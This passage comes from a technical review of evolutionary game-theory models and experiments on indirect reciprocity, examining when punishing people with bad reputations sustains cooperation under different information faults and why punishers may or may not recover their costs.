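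The useful range runs from q = 0.43 to q = 0.5, which corresponds to assessment error rates between 25% and about 29%. Even within this range, the gain is small. At the upper end, people earn about 0.125 per round, compared with a maximum of 1 without errors.

Harsher punishment makes cooperation stable at lower values of q, but it also increases the loss from each undeserved bad reputation. In this example, the useful range disappears when β is 2.5 or more. Milder punishment widens the range somewhat. It is widest at a β of about 1.35, where it runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.5, but even this range requires observers to get at least a quarter of reputations wrong.

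Punishment can also stabilise help that leaves the helper and recipient worse off in total, which happens when b is smaller than c. The CP condition can still hold in that case because it depends on b + β, but universal defection always gives a higher payoff.

Populations may still keep punishing. If both types of norm are stable, a person in a CP population who stops punishing gets a bad reputation and is then punished, so nobody gains by being the first to stop. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated one way this could change. Two groups followed different norms, and people interacted only within their own group but could move to the other if its members earned more. The more efficient norm quickly took over.

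### Defections that nobody notices

In the 2009 model, a mistake is as likely to give a good person a bad name as a bad person a good one. Murase argues that this leaves out a common case, in which observers often mistake defection for help but rarely mistake help for defection. This happens because defectors have an incentive to disguise what they do, while cooperators want everyone to see it.

Unreliable reputations and unnoticed defections weaken the threat to defectors in the same way, because q and ξ enter the condition for helping as a product, but they affect the population's payoff very differently. The table uses b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 3, with the product q·ξ fixed at 0.4. In every row the CD norm fails, since 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 is less than 1, and the CP norm is stable, since 0.4 × 5 = 2 is more than 1.

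| Reliability q | Detectability ξ | People with bad names | Payoff under the CP norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 30% | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 25% | −0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.4 | almost none | 1.00 |

When reputations are reliable but defections are hard to detect, cooperation depends on the threat of punishment, though people are hardly ever punished. Everyone helps people of good reputation because refusing saves 1 but carries a 40% risk of losing 5, an expected loss of 2. Since nobody refuses, nobody gets a bad reputation, and people receive the full b − c.

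When defections are easy to detect but reputations are unreliable, the incentive to help is just as strong. But 30% of people have bad reputations at any time, mostly through no fault of their own. Each meeting with one of them lowers total payoff by 3.5, and people would be better off in a population of defectors. In this example, people do better under the CP norm than under universal defection only if fewer than about 22% of them have bad reputations.

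Missed defections also affect the choice between CD norms. Under stern judging, observers may mistake a donor's justified refusal to help a bad person for help, and condemn the donor. Under simple standing, observers approve of both actions, so this mistake doesn't affect the donor's reputation. With μ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.4, for instance, 90% of people have good reputations under simple standing and about 81% under stern judging.

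Punishment can compensate for poor detection. The next table shows how harsh it has to be if b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and the assessment error is 2%. The payoffs follow from Murase's formulas, with β just above the required level.

| Detectability ξ | β has to exceed | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (refusing is enough) | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 0.80 |
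| 5% | 18.8 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 50.1 | −0.03 |

Without punishment, cooperation needs a detectability of at least 52%. With punishment, it can survive and still yield a net benefit when observers notice only one defection in 20. At that level of detection, however, the penalty is almost 19 times the cost of helping, and 2% of people are at risk of suffering it at any time, nearly all of them innocent. Harsher punishment can therefore make up for poor detection only as long as false accusations are rare.

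Murase suggests that a society could adopt this asymmetry on purpose. When observers are unsure what a person did, it may be better to count the person as good than to guess. More defectors then escape punishment, and the society makes up for this by imposing harsher punishments on those it catches.

### Acts that nobody sees, and names that nobody knows

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, separate two kinds of missing information that sound almost the same.

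Under incomplete observation, observers see a donor's action only with probability q_o. If they miss it, the donor keeps their old reputation. This changes neither the conditions for stability nor the level of cooperation, although one would expect it to weaken the incentive to help.

Suppose that observers see one action in four. Helping then has only a quarter of the usual chance of affecting the donor's reputation. But a new reputation now lasts for four turns as donor, on average, instead of one, so it affects how the person is treated in four meetings as a recipient. Under a CD norm, a good reputation is therefore worth 4b, and the expected gain from helping is a quarter of that, which is b, as before. Kim and Murase prove that the same cancellation occurs under third-order norms.

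This requires people to stay in the population long enough to repair a bad reputation. If observers see one action in a hundred, a person with a bad reputation has to act as donor about a hundred times before anyone reconsiders it, so someone who will leave sooner has little reason to start helping. The result also depends on public assessment. If each person judges privately, people's opinions agree less when they observe fewer actions, and Murase and Hilbe prove that no second-order norm can keep cooperation stable when a single observer sees each act.

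In the other kind, reputation fading, the recipient's reputation is available only with probability q_f. Otherwise the donor and all observers treat the recipient as unknown. A norm now needs a rule for unknown people. For everybody to cooperate when errors are rare, donors must help them, and observers must approve of that help. The remaining choice is whether donors refuse to help people who are known to be bad or punish them.

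A good name now matters only when people know it, since strangers receive help anyway. Without punishment, cooperation is stable if

q_f · b > c,

and with punishment it is stable if

q_f · (b + β) > max(c, α).

Without punishment, the condition is the one Nowak and Sigmund found for image scorers who sometimes don't know a recipient's score. With b = 2 and c = 1, donors have to know at least half of recipients' reputations. If they can also punish, with α = 0.5 and β = 3, they need to know only a fifth.

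Under incomplete observation, a defector with a bad reputation keeps it until observers see them help a good person (or refuse a bad one, if the norm excuses that). Under fading, by contrast, the same defector is treated as a stranger in a share 1 − q_f of meetings and receives help each time.

One benefit of fading is that even shunning reaches full cooperation, because people with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping a recipient whose reputation is unknown. In Masuda's model, meetings with outsiders gave the same chance to people with a bad reputation in their own group.

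Kim and Murase count 24 deterministic norms that sustain full cooperation when reputations fade by refusing to help people with bad reputations, and five that do so by punishing them. The norms that use punishment are no less efficient, because nearly everyone is good or unknown, so punishment is rare. Kim and Murase compare these norms to the legal principle of "innocent until proven guilty".

### Five information faults compared

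Kim and Murase then compare these two cases with assessment errors, implementation errors and perception errors, their term for defections that observers mistake for help.

In the table, a is the accuracy of the information in each case (q_o, q_f, q, 1 − ε and ξ respectively). The verdicts are Kim and Murase's, and the payoffs are calculated from their formulas with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5, β = 3 and a = 0.4.

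| Fault | Refusing the bad is enough if | Punishing the bad works if | Payoff with punishment | Verdict on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete observation | b > c | b + β > max(c, α) | 1.00 | Not necessary |
| Reputation fading | a·b > c | a(b + β) > max(c, α) | 1.00 | Effective |
| Assessment error | a·b > c | a(b + β) > max(c, α) | −0.35 | Ineffective |
| Implementation error | a·b > c | a·b + β > max(c, α) | −1.06 | Ineffective |
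| Perception error | a·b > c | a(b + β) > c and b + β > α | 1.00 | Effective |

Kim and Murase give the stricter requirement a(b + β) > max(c, α) for perception errors. For the rule that accepts only punishment, the table uses Murase's earlier condition, which allows a higher α. The two conditions differ only if punishing costs more than helping.

Every fault except incomplete observation raises the benefit needed for cooperation by the same factor. At an accuracy of 0.4, b must be more than 2.5 times c if donors can only refuse to help. Punishment removes this requirement in all four cases. The cases differ in how many people have bad reputations once everyone follows the norm.

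Fading and perception errors let some defectors pass as good or unknown. They don't damage cooperators' reputations, so when everyone cooperates there is hardly anyone to punish. Assessment and implementation errors give cooperators bad reputations. In the example with implementation errors, people who want to help fail 60% of the time, so 37.5% of them have bad reputations at any moment. The population then loses more by punishing well-meaning people than it gains from their help.

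Kim and Murase suggest that, in general, punishment works well if it is rarely carried out. It helps against faults that let free riders go unnoticed, but does harm when faults lower cooperation by causing cooperators to be labelled bad.

Calling punishment "ineffective" is a little too strong for the two harmful faults, assessment errors and implementation errors. Ohtsuki and colleagues found a narrow range in which punishment helps despite assessment errors, and Kim and Murase's formulas imply a similar range for implementation errors. For example, with an accuracy of 0.48 and a mild punishment of β = 0.1, refusing help is not quite enough to sustain cooperation, but punishing is, and people earn about 0.11 per round. Such cases require a light penalty and an accuracy just below the level at which refusing help would be enough.

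Real populations presumably have several faults at once, so a village may overlook most thefts and also accuse some innocent people. The payoff formula suggests comparing the gain from cooperation with the share of people who have undeserved bad reputations, multiplied by the payoff each punishment destroys. The number of thieves who get away affects only how severe the penalty has to be.

### Norms that also consider the donor's own name

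Most of these results concern second-order norms, under which observers ignore the donor's previous reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues extend the stability conditions to third-order norms with punishment, testing each action rule against all 80 alternatives. When errors are vanishingly rare, the norms that sustain full cooperation fall into six classes. The classes differ in how a good donor treats a bad recipient and how a bad donor treats a good one.

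| Good donor meets bad recipient | Bad donor meets good recipient | Cooperation is stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Helps | b > c |
| Punishes | Helps | b + β > max(c, α) |
| Refuses | Refuses | b > 2c |
| Punishes | Refuses | b + β > max(2c, c + α) |
| Refuses | Punishes | b > 2c − α |
| Punishes | Punishes | b + β > max(2c − α, c) |

The leading eight are the norms under which good donors refuse to help bad people and bad donors help good ones. If a norm instead lets a bad donor regain a good name by refusing to help a good person, the benefit b of help has to exceed twice its cost c for cooperation to be stable. Such a norm is lenient because someone who loses their good name saves c the next time they meet a good recipient. A good name is then worth only b − c, which has to exceed c.

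If donors with a good reputation punish people with a bad one, a good reputation is worth β more under either kind of norm. For example, with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the lenient norm is not stable, but adding punishment with α = 0.5 and β = 3 makes it stable.

Bad donors can also use the punishing action to recover their good name. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret this as an apology. The more payoff a donor gives up to apologise, the easier cooperation is to sustain, because losing a good name then saves the donor less. The interpretation is strained, because in the model the action also takes β from a recipient who has done nothing wrong. It would fit better if the action were a fine or penance that hurt only the donor.

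These conditions apply when errors are close to zero, so nobody pays for undeserved punishment. The stability conditions alone don't establish whether third-order norms would widen the narrow range in which punishment is efficient.

### A case where punishment raises welfare

In all the comparisons so far, everyone in the population follows the same rule. Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, reach a more favourable conclusion about punishment for a population that always contains defectors.

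In the model, cooperators who received help in the previous round help the next recipient, whoever it is. Otherwise, they help recipients with a good reputation and punish those with a bad one. A person has a good reputation only if they have followed this whole strategy. The model assumes that everyone agrees on who is good and that nobody makes mistakes.

Because people who have just received help don't discriminate, defectors still get some help and never disappear. Without punishment, the share of cooperators settles at (b − 2c)/(b − c), which is two thirds when b = 4 and c = 1. Punishment increases this share, but cooperators then have to start above a threshold share, or defectors take over. Sasaki and Uchida show that if b/c is high enough and punishment takes enough from the recipient relative to its cost, the average payoff also rises, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

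The defectors also protect the cooperators against ALLC. ALLC players help everyone, including defectors, and observers condemn this, so ALLC players get bad reputations and are punished. Without defectors, ALLC players would keep their good reputations and could spread by drift. Nowak and Sigmund found a similar effect under image scoring, where frequent small invasions by defectors protected a cooperative population.

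This doesn't overturn the narrow-margin result, because the two studies compare punishment with different alternatives. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare it with a norm that keeps everybody cooperating by refusing to help people of bad reputation, whereas Sasaki and Uchida compare it with a mixture that includes many defectors. In Sasaki and Uchida's error-free setting, a population that used simple standing would earn the full b − c without punishing anyone. Their result matters for populations that can't get rid of defectors. It also agrees with Kim and Murase's interpretation, since without mistakes no one who follows the strategy gets a bad reputation.

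Sasaki and Uchida also argue that the mixture is more robust to the cost of keeping track of reputations. They find that without the pay-it-forward part of the strategy, even a tiny cost lets ALLC displace the cooperators who punish. That conclusion depends on the absence of errors, because when there is nobody bad to punish, cooperators who check reputations behave exactly like ALLC, and any extra cost leaves them with a lower payoff.

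A few errors change this. In Murase's model with perfect detection, b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5, β = 3 and an assessment error of 2%, an ALLC player in a CP population helps the 2% of recipients who have bad reputations and gets a bad reputation for it. The ALLC player then earns about 0.11 less per round than the punishers. The punishing population can therefore bear a cost of checking reputations of up to a tenth of c, although a small amount of undeserved punishment persists.

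### What these models leave open

Every condition in this section assumes that the whole population agrees on who is good. Disagreement probably weakens punishment more than it weakens refusal to help. An observer who thinks well of the person punished sees an unprovoked attack, and unless punishing costs more than helping, the norm is stable only if the observer condemns it. Under the widest CP norm, observers also condemn help for people they consider bad, which is the feature that made stern judging so fragile under private assessment.

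Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations in which each person kept a private list of reputations. Individual errors could destroy cooperation, but it became as stable as predicted when people sampled each other's opinions often enough. These results held with small rates of failed actions and faulty memory, as long as such mistakes were not too frequent.

Murase suggests that punishment might help under private assessment by making free riders easier to tell apart from people who follow the norm. Under a CD norm, a defector and a discriminator both refuse to help bad people, and an observer who doesn't share the donor's opinion of the recipient can't tell which is which. Under a CP norm, the discriminator gives up some of its own payoff to punish bad people while the defector does nothing, so an observer can recognise the defector from the refusal alone. Whether this advantage outweighs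 the damage from disputed punishments is unknown.

The models also don't explain how punishment first spreads. ALLD is stable whatever punishment options are available, and a lone punisher among defectors loses α to gain a good reputation that nobody rewards. Murase lists this as a major open question and conjectures that punishment evolves where observing actions is costly and prone to error.

Ozaki and Ihara (2025) offer a partial answer with a different set-up, in which a third person watches each meeting and can punish a donor who refuses a good recipient. Observers approve of those who punish. In one example, with b = 15, c = 10, α = 10, β = 20 and a 90% chance of another round, image scorers who don't punish must make up about 89% of the population to do better than defectors. Image scorers who punish need to make up only about 48%, so a few punishers would still do worse than defectors.

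Ozaki and Ihara also ran simulations with 100 individuals in which random mutations kept introducing new behaviour. When both punishing and approval of punishers could evolve, populations moved from defection to cooperation much sooner, but they did not stay cooperative for longer. Punishment seemed to speed up the collapse of cooperation because punishers also penalised people who had failed to help by mistake.

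## The punisher's own reputation

The punishing norms above are stable because observers condemn donors who fail to punish a bad person. If observers ignored such failures, people who help but leave the punishing to others would earn more than the punishers. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why people punish defectors*, call these people second-order free riders.

In a hypothetical village, 100 people maintain a ditch together. Everyone means to work, but in any week about five stay away because of illness or accidents. A villager who pays 0.5 to fine each absentee spends about 2.5 a week. A villager who works but never fines anyone gets the same benefit from the ditch and keeps the 2.5. Fining therefore declines, and once it is rare, villagers gain by staying away on purpose. If nobody ever missed a week, the two villagers would earn the same.

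Condemning people who fail to punish solves the problem of people avoiding the cost of punishing, but observers then have to notice when someone should have punished and didn't. The problem would be simpler if punishing cost nothing or if punishers recovered the cost later.

### Punishing by refusing to help

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, remove the cost of punishing by linking a collective task to later mutual aid. In their model, groups of s people form at random. Each member first decides, once, whether to contribute to a collective good. Contributing has a net cost d and produces a benefit B shared by the other members.

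A mutual aid stage follows, lasting t rounds on average. In each round, one randomly chosen member becomes needy, and each of the others can give up c so that this member gains b. Everyone starts in good standing, but anyone who doesn't contribute is in bad standing for life. Contributors can lose and regain good standing as under simple standing.

| Strategy | Contributes to the collective good | Helps in mutual aid |
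|---|---|---|
| Defector | No | Nobody |
| Cooperator | Yes | Everyone |
| Shunner | Yes | Only people in good standing |
| Reciprocator | No | People who help others, whether or not they contributed |

Despite their name, Shunners don't follow the shunning norm. In a population of Shunners, a Defector saves d but never receives any help. Defectors therefore can't invade if

(b − c) · (1 − ε) · [t(1 − ε) + ε] · (s − 1)/s > d.

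The left side is what a Shunner gains from mutual aid over a lifetime. The factor 1 − ε is the chance that intended help succeeds, and the square bracket is the average number of rounds in which the needy person is in good standing. With b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.05, groups of 100 and 20 rounds, the gain is about 17.9, so the group can enforce any contribution that costs less than that. Enforcing a contribution that costs 5 takes only about six rounds of mutual aid.

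Cooperators are the second-order free riders in this model, but they earn less than Shunners. After the first round, about one needy person in 20 is in bad standing because of a recent mistake. A Cooperator pays c to help this person, while a Shunner refuses, keeps the money and stays in good standing. In the example, this saves the Shunner about 0.9 over a lifetime. Mistakes therefore make Shunners richer, unlike the villager who fines absentees, who loses money because of them.

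But that saving comes from refusing people who slipped during mutual aid, not people who never contributed. Someone who contributes and shuns those who slip, but overlooks missing contributions, would do exactly as well as a Shunner as long as everyone contributes. Panchanathan and Boyd don't include this type. It could spread by chance, and Reciprocators could then invade because nobody would hold their missing contributions against them. Occasional failures to contribute would probably prevent this, because the lenient type would lower its own payoff by helping people whom Shunners refuse. Panchanathan and Boyd left such failures out and say that including them doesn't change the results qualitatively.

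### Any norm will do, but new ones are hard to start

The benefit B doesn't appear in the condition, so the threat of exclusion can enforce a contribution that costs 5 and is worth 1 to the others, such as a pointless ceremony, as easily as a useful one.

A collective task is also hard to introduce into a population that already practises mutual aid. A rare Shunner among Reciprocators condemns nearly everyone for not contributing and refuses to help them. The Reciprocators consider these refusals unjustified and stop helping the Shunner. The same kind of disagreement undermines second-order norms under private assessment, although here it arises without anyone making a mistake.

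Shunners can still spread if they meet each other more often than chance would predict, for example because relatives live together. With b = 2, c = 1, B = 10 and d = 1, Panchanathan and Boyd's approximation implies that Shunners beyond the number expected by chance must make up about 8% of a Shunner's group if mutual aid lasts two rounds, and about 29% if it lasts 20. Reciprocators are harder to displace when mutual aid lasts longer because Shunners have more help to lose. Against Defectors, longer mutual aid instead helps Shunners, who can then invade with very little clustering. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that competition between groups, or the spread of ideas from successful groups, could explain how the link between the two stages arises.

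Group members must know who contributed, which rules out tasks like the coauthored report where only the total is visible. They must also know whether each refusal had a good reason, and they must agree on both. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone recognises every mistake as a mistake, and they say it is unclear how errors of perception would affect the result.

### Deterring people who know you punish

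Refusing help works as a punishment only if people need help regularly. If they don't, punishing someone takes a fine or a fight, which leaves the punisher worse off. The punisher can still make up for this loss if others learn about the punishment and treat the punisher better.

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, study two players who each decide whether to pay c to give the other b. Each can then pay α to make a partner who gave nothing lose β. Suppose first that players know nothing about their partners. In a population where everyone gives and would punish defectors, nobody has to punish, so people who give but don't punish earn the same as punishers and increase by chance. Once the share of punishers falls below c/β, defectors earn more than givers and take over.

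Now suppose that givers sometimes find out that a partner never punishes, and then give that partner nothing. If this happens in 10% of meetings and b = 3, a non-punisher loses 0.3 per meeting on average. Punishers lose nothing, because everybody gives to them. The share of non-punishers then shrinks instead of drifting. Sigmund and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small chance of discovery is enough to cause this.

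This result assumes that nobody fails to give by mistake. If 5% of gifts fail, a punisher with α = 1 loses 0.05 per meeting, and the chance of discovery has to exceed about 1.8% to make up for this loss. The required level of information is still low, but it depends on how often people make this mistake.

A population of defectors who never punish also remains stable. With c = 1, α = 1 and β = 2, people who give and punish must make up about two thirds of the population before they do better than the defectors. If β is 4, they need only 40%.

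Sigmund and colleagues also replaced the fine with a reward that the recipient pays to the donor. Reputation then produces endless fluctuations instead of a stable cooperative state, because when everybody gives, rewarders have to pay in every meeting, while punishers have nobody to punish.

### How much information deterrence needs

In *The evolution of punishment through reputation*, dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind (2011) show that punishing can benefit the punisher in the long run if a reputation for it makes others more likely to help them. Punishment still evolved when they simulated up to 40 strategies, including some that punished cooperators.

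Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, calculate how much information is required. A donor decides whether to help, and the recipient can then pay α to make the donor lose β. Recipients punish only refusals, only help, both or neither. Donors always help, never help, or are opportunists, who help only if they expect the recipient to punish only refusals. When opportunists know nothing about the recipient, some help by default and others refuse.

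Consider a recipient who punishes refusals in a population of opportunists who refuse by default. Let θ be the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. With probability θ the donor helps and the recipient gains b. Otherwise the donor refuses and the recipient pays α to punish. A recipient who never punishes gets nothing in either case. Punishing therefore pays if θb > (1 − θ)α, or

θ > α/(α + b).

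This is Hilbe and Traulsen's threshold for large populations. With b = 4 and α = 1, donors need to know the recipient's record in 20% of meetings. The threshold hardly depends on the cost of helping or on how much the punishment hurts, as long as it hurts enough to make helping the better choice. It is higher than the tiny chance in Sigmund and colleagues' model because most donors here start out refusing, so a punisher loses payoff on many punishments before they bring in any help.

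In simulations with 80 players, cooperation and punishment of refusals were both rare below the threshold and common above it. Both evolved even when nobody punished refusals at the start, because opportunists replaced defectors by chance and made punishing worthwhile. Cooperation could still collapse if opportunists drifted into helping everybody, because punishing then brought no benefit. Hilbe and Traulsen found that punishment of refusals remained common even when every punished donor hit back. With β = 3, punishing then also costs 3, and the formula gives a threshold of about 43%.

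The donor only has to know how this recipient reacts to a refusal, which is much less than a social norm requires. It doesn't matter whether the recipient is good, and nobody has to agree about anyone's standing. But a reputation for punishing protects only the punisher, because an opportunist who helps a known punisher will refuse the next person known to be harmless. The threshold rises in larger groups, and Hilbe and Traulsen suggest this may be why large societies rely on central institutions for punishment.

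Looking up a partner's record may also cost something. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) presents a model in which deterrence can still evolve if people can observe recent punishments at some cost.

### Punishing cooperators

In most models of punishment, only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished. In experiments, some people also pay to punish those who contributed a lot, which researchers call antisocial punishment.

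Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, tested how much this restriction matters. In their model, players contribute to a public good, defect, or stay out and take a fixed payoff. This payoff is higher than what a group of defectors earns and lower than what a group of contributors earns. Each player can then punish contributors, defectors, people who stayed out, or any combination of them. That makes 3 × 8 = 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random choices of the payoffs:

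| Allowed punishment | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only contributors punish, and only defectors | 87% |
| All 24 strategies | 34% |

Without punishment, the population cycles as defectors displace contributors, people who stay out displace defectors, and contributors displace people who stay out. Punishment can stop this cycle at any point, since people who stay out can use it against contributors as well as contributors can use it against defectors. With all strategies available, players punished contributors about as often as defectors (40% and 41%).

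Nobody in this model has a reputation, so someone who punishes a contributor has nothing to lose later. The same was true in Hilbe and Traulsen's model when donors had no information. Antisocial punishment then became fairly common by chance, because there were hardly any cooperators to punish and so the strategy did not lower its users' payoffs. Above the information threshold it disappeared, because antisocial punishers lost help they would otherwise have received. An opportunist refuses to help a recipient known to punish helpers, since refusing saves c and avoids the punishment.

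If third parties judge punishers, they have to condemn the punishment of good people, as they do under the stable punishing norms above when punishing costs less than helping. To do this, they have to know what the punished person did. Knowing this is enough to protect people who helped, but protecting people who refused someone for a good reason takes second-order information.

Most models that reward punishers leave out antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who helped. Ozaki and Ihara's first model, for example, has no strategy that does this. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows every strategy. In its model, coordinated punishment can emerge from individual interactions, but coordinated antisocial punishment can also undermine cooperation.

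Hilbe and Traulsen's result leads them to doubt that punishment can enforce arbitrary norms, whereas Panchanathan and Boyd conclude that it can. They disagree because their models differ in who benefits from punishment. Hilbe and Traulsen's recipients punish on their own behalf, so they gain only by demanding behaviour that is useful to them. Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners apply a rule that the whole group shares, and a single member who dropped a pointless requirement would gain nothing.

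### What happens when people can do both

In an experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006), Rockenbach and Milinski let people choose whether to play with punishment. Students in Erfurt played 20 rounds of a public goods game in sets of eight. Before each round, they chose between a group in which players could build a reputation and one in which they could also punish. In a comparison experiment, the choice was between a group with only punishment and one with neither punishment nor reputation.

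In both experiments, 70% of players initially chose the group without punishment. In the first, players increasingly moved to the group that had both punishment and reputation. They punished less often there than players with punishment alone, which cut the cost of punishment by two thirds, and they contributed more than players under any other arrangement. The remaining punishments fell more heavily on the worst free riders. This agrees with the finding that punishment works best when people rarely have to use it. However, the players chose their own groups, so some of the effect may be due to which players moved.

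Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers*, used a design much closer to the donation game. Their 140 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten with random partners. A donor could pay 200 francs (the experimental currency) to give the recipient 250, do nothing, or pay 50 to punish the recipient. Punishment took 250 francs from the recipient in one version of the experiment and nothing in the other. Donors saw the recipient's last three actions and could pay a little to see what the recipient had known when choosing them.

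People helped in 61.2% of cases when hurting was harmful and in 60.0% when it was symbolic, so the threat of punishment didn't increase cooperation. Donors used harmful punishment in only 3.4% of their choices. But it changed who earned most. Ule and colleagues sorted participants by the strategy that matched their choices over the first 90 rounds:

| Strategy | Share, symbolic | Share, harmful | Francs per round, symbolic | Francs per round, harmful |
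|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 9.6% | 10.5% | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Helps only to repair own record | 7.7% | 10.5% | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Always helps | 7.7% | 9.2% | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Rewards by image scoring | 50.0% | 39.5% | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Rewards by standing | 25.0% | 17.1% | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Punishes by image scoring | 0% | 5.3% | – | −5.4 |
| Punishes by standing | 0% | 7.9% | – | 6.4 |

Defectors did best when punishment was symbolic, earning 23.7 francs per round, and badly when it was harmful, earning 6.2. In the harmful version, donors hurt them in 12.8% of cases. Since players were recipients about half the time, this cost a defector about 16 francs per round, which is nearly all of the difference.

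The table also shows second-order free riding. People who rewarded others but never punished earned about 14 francs, while the punishers, who had made defection unprofitable, earned 6.4 or less. Only about ten participants were punishers, so their exact earnings are uncertain. Rewarders' advantage over defectors in the harmful version is also statistically weak (P = 0.068). Still, the punishing norms in the models would be unstable if punishers did this badly.

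The benefit of helping was only 1.25 times its cost. Under the baseline condition, refusing to help bad people would sustain cooperation only if q were above 0.8, whereas punishing them would lower the threshold to 0.4. The lower threshold assumes that donors punish every bad recipient, but the participants mostly did nothing.

### Do punishers get their money back?

In *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation*, dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind (2013) ran a helping game with observers in which players knew who had punished, and controlled for other effects on reputation. They found that others helped punishers more often, which fully made up for the cost of punishing.

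This seems to contradict the low earnings of punishers in the experiment by Ule and colleagues. A possible explanation is that donors there punished people for how they had treated others, and a recipient couldn't immediately punish a donor who refused to help. A donor therefore had little more to fear from a known punisher than from anybody else, whereas the deterrence models assume that donors fear known punishers more.

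Bystanders may also value punishers for their character. *Third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) distinguishes this from deterrence. People may help punishers because the punishment looks just, or give way to them out of fear. Third parties who punished received rewards, but those who helped received more.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, explain why people might trust punishers. In their model, punishing is more often a small sacrifice for trustworthy people than for exploitative people, for example because the institutions that reward honesty also reward deterring selfishness. If the expected harm from exploitative partners is twice the expected gain from trustworthy ones, punishing is a useful signal when trustworthy people are more than twice as likely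 to find it a small sacrifice. Helping is usually more informative, so when people can do both, observers should pay less attention to punishment.

Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 400 pairs in each condition. Depending on the condition, the first player could punish a selfish stranger, help a stranger, or both. The partner then decided how much money to entrust to the first player. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the first player chose how much to return.

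| | Only punishing possible | Punishing, when helping was also possible | Only helping possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% |
| Extra money entrusted to them | 16 points | 4 points | 39 points |
| Extra money they returned | 8 points | none | 25 points |

The last two rows give the differences, in percentage points, between players who punished or helped and those who didn't. Punishers were more trustworthy when helping wasn't possible. When it was possible, punishing barely predicted trustworthiness, and partners mostly ignored it. In indirect reciprocity, people can nearly always see whether someone helps, so models that treat a reputation for punishing like a reputation for helping probably overestimate its value.

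More recent experiments also cast doubt on the idea that punishing makes people popular. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) appears from its title to have found no such competition. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* (2023) reports that observers disapproved of punishment whatever the reason for the free rider's behaviour. Members of a public goods group punish people who have cheated them, so their punishment may look more like revenge than the third-party punishment in the study by Jordan and colleagues.

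Hilbe and Traulsen also cite a later experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski, which found that people hide severe punishments when they want others to accept them as partners. A deterrence model predicts the opposite, because punishers gain only if others know they punish. People might want to seem severe to anyone who could cheat them and kind to potential partners, but none of these models includes both audiences.

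Ozaki and Ihara used simulations to study whether valuing punishers can itself evolve. Individuals who gave punishers credit did better than others while cooperation was becoming established, but their advantage was much smaller once cooperation was common. Ozaki and Ihara suggest that this is because people differ most in their willingness to help during the transition, when those who punish are also more likely to help. Once nearly everybody helps, observers learn little from a punisher's record.
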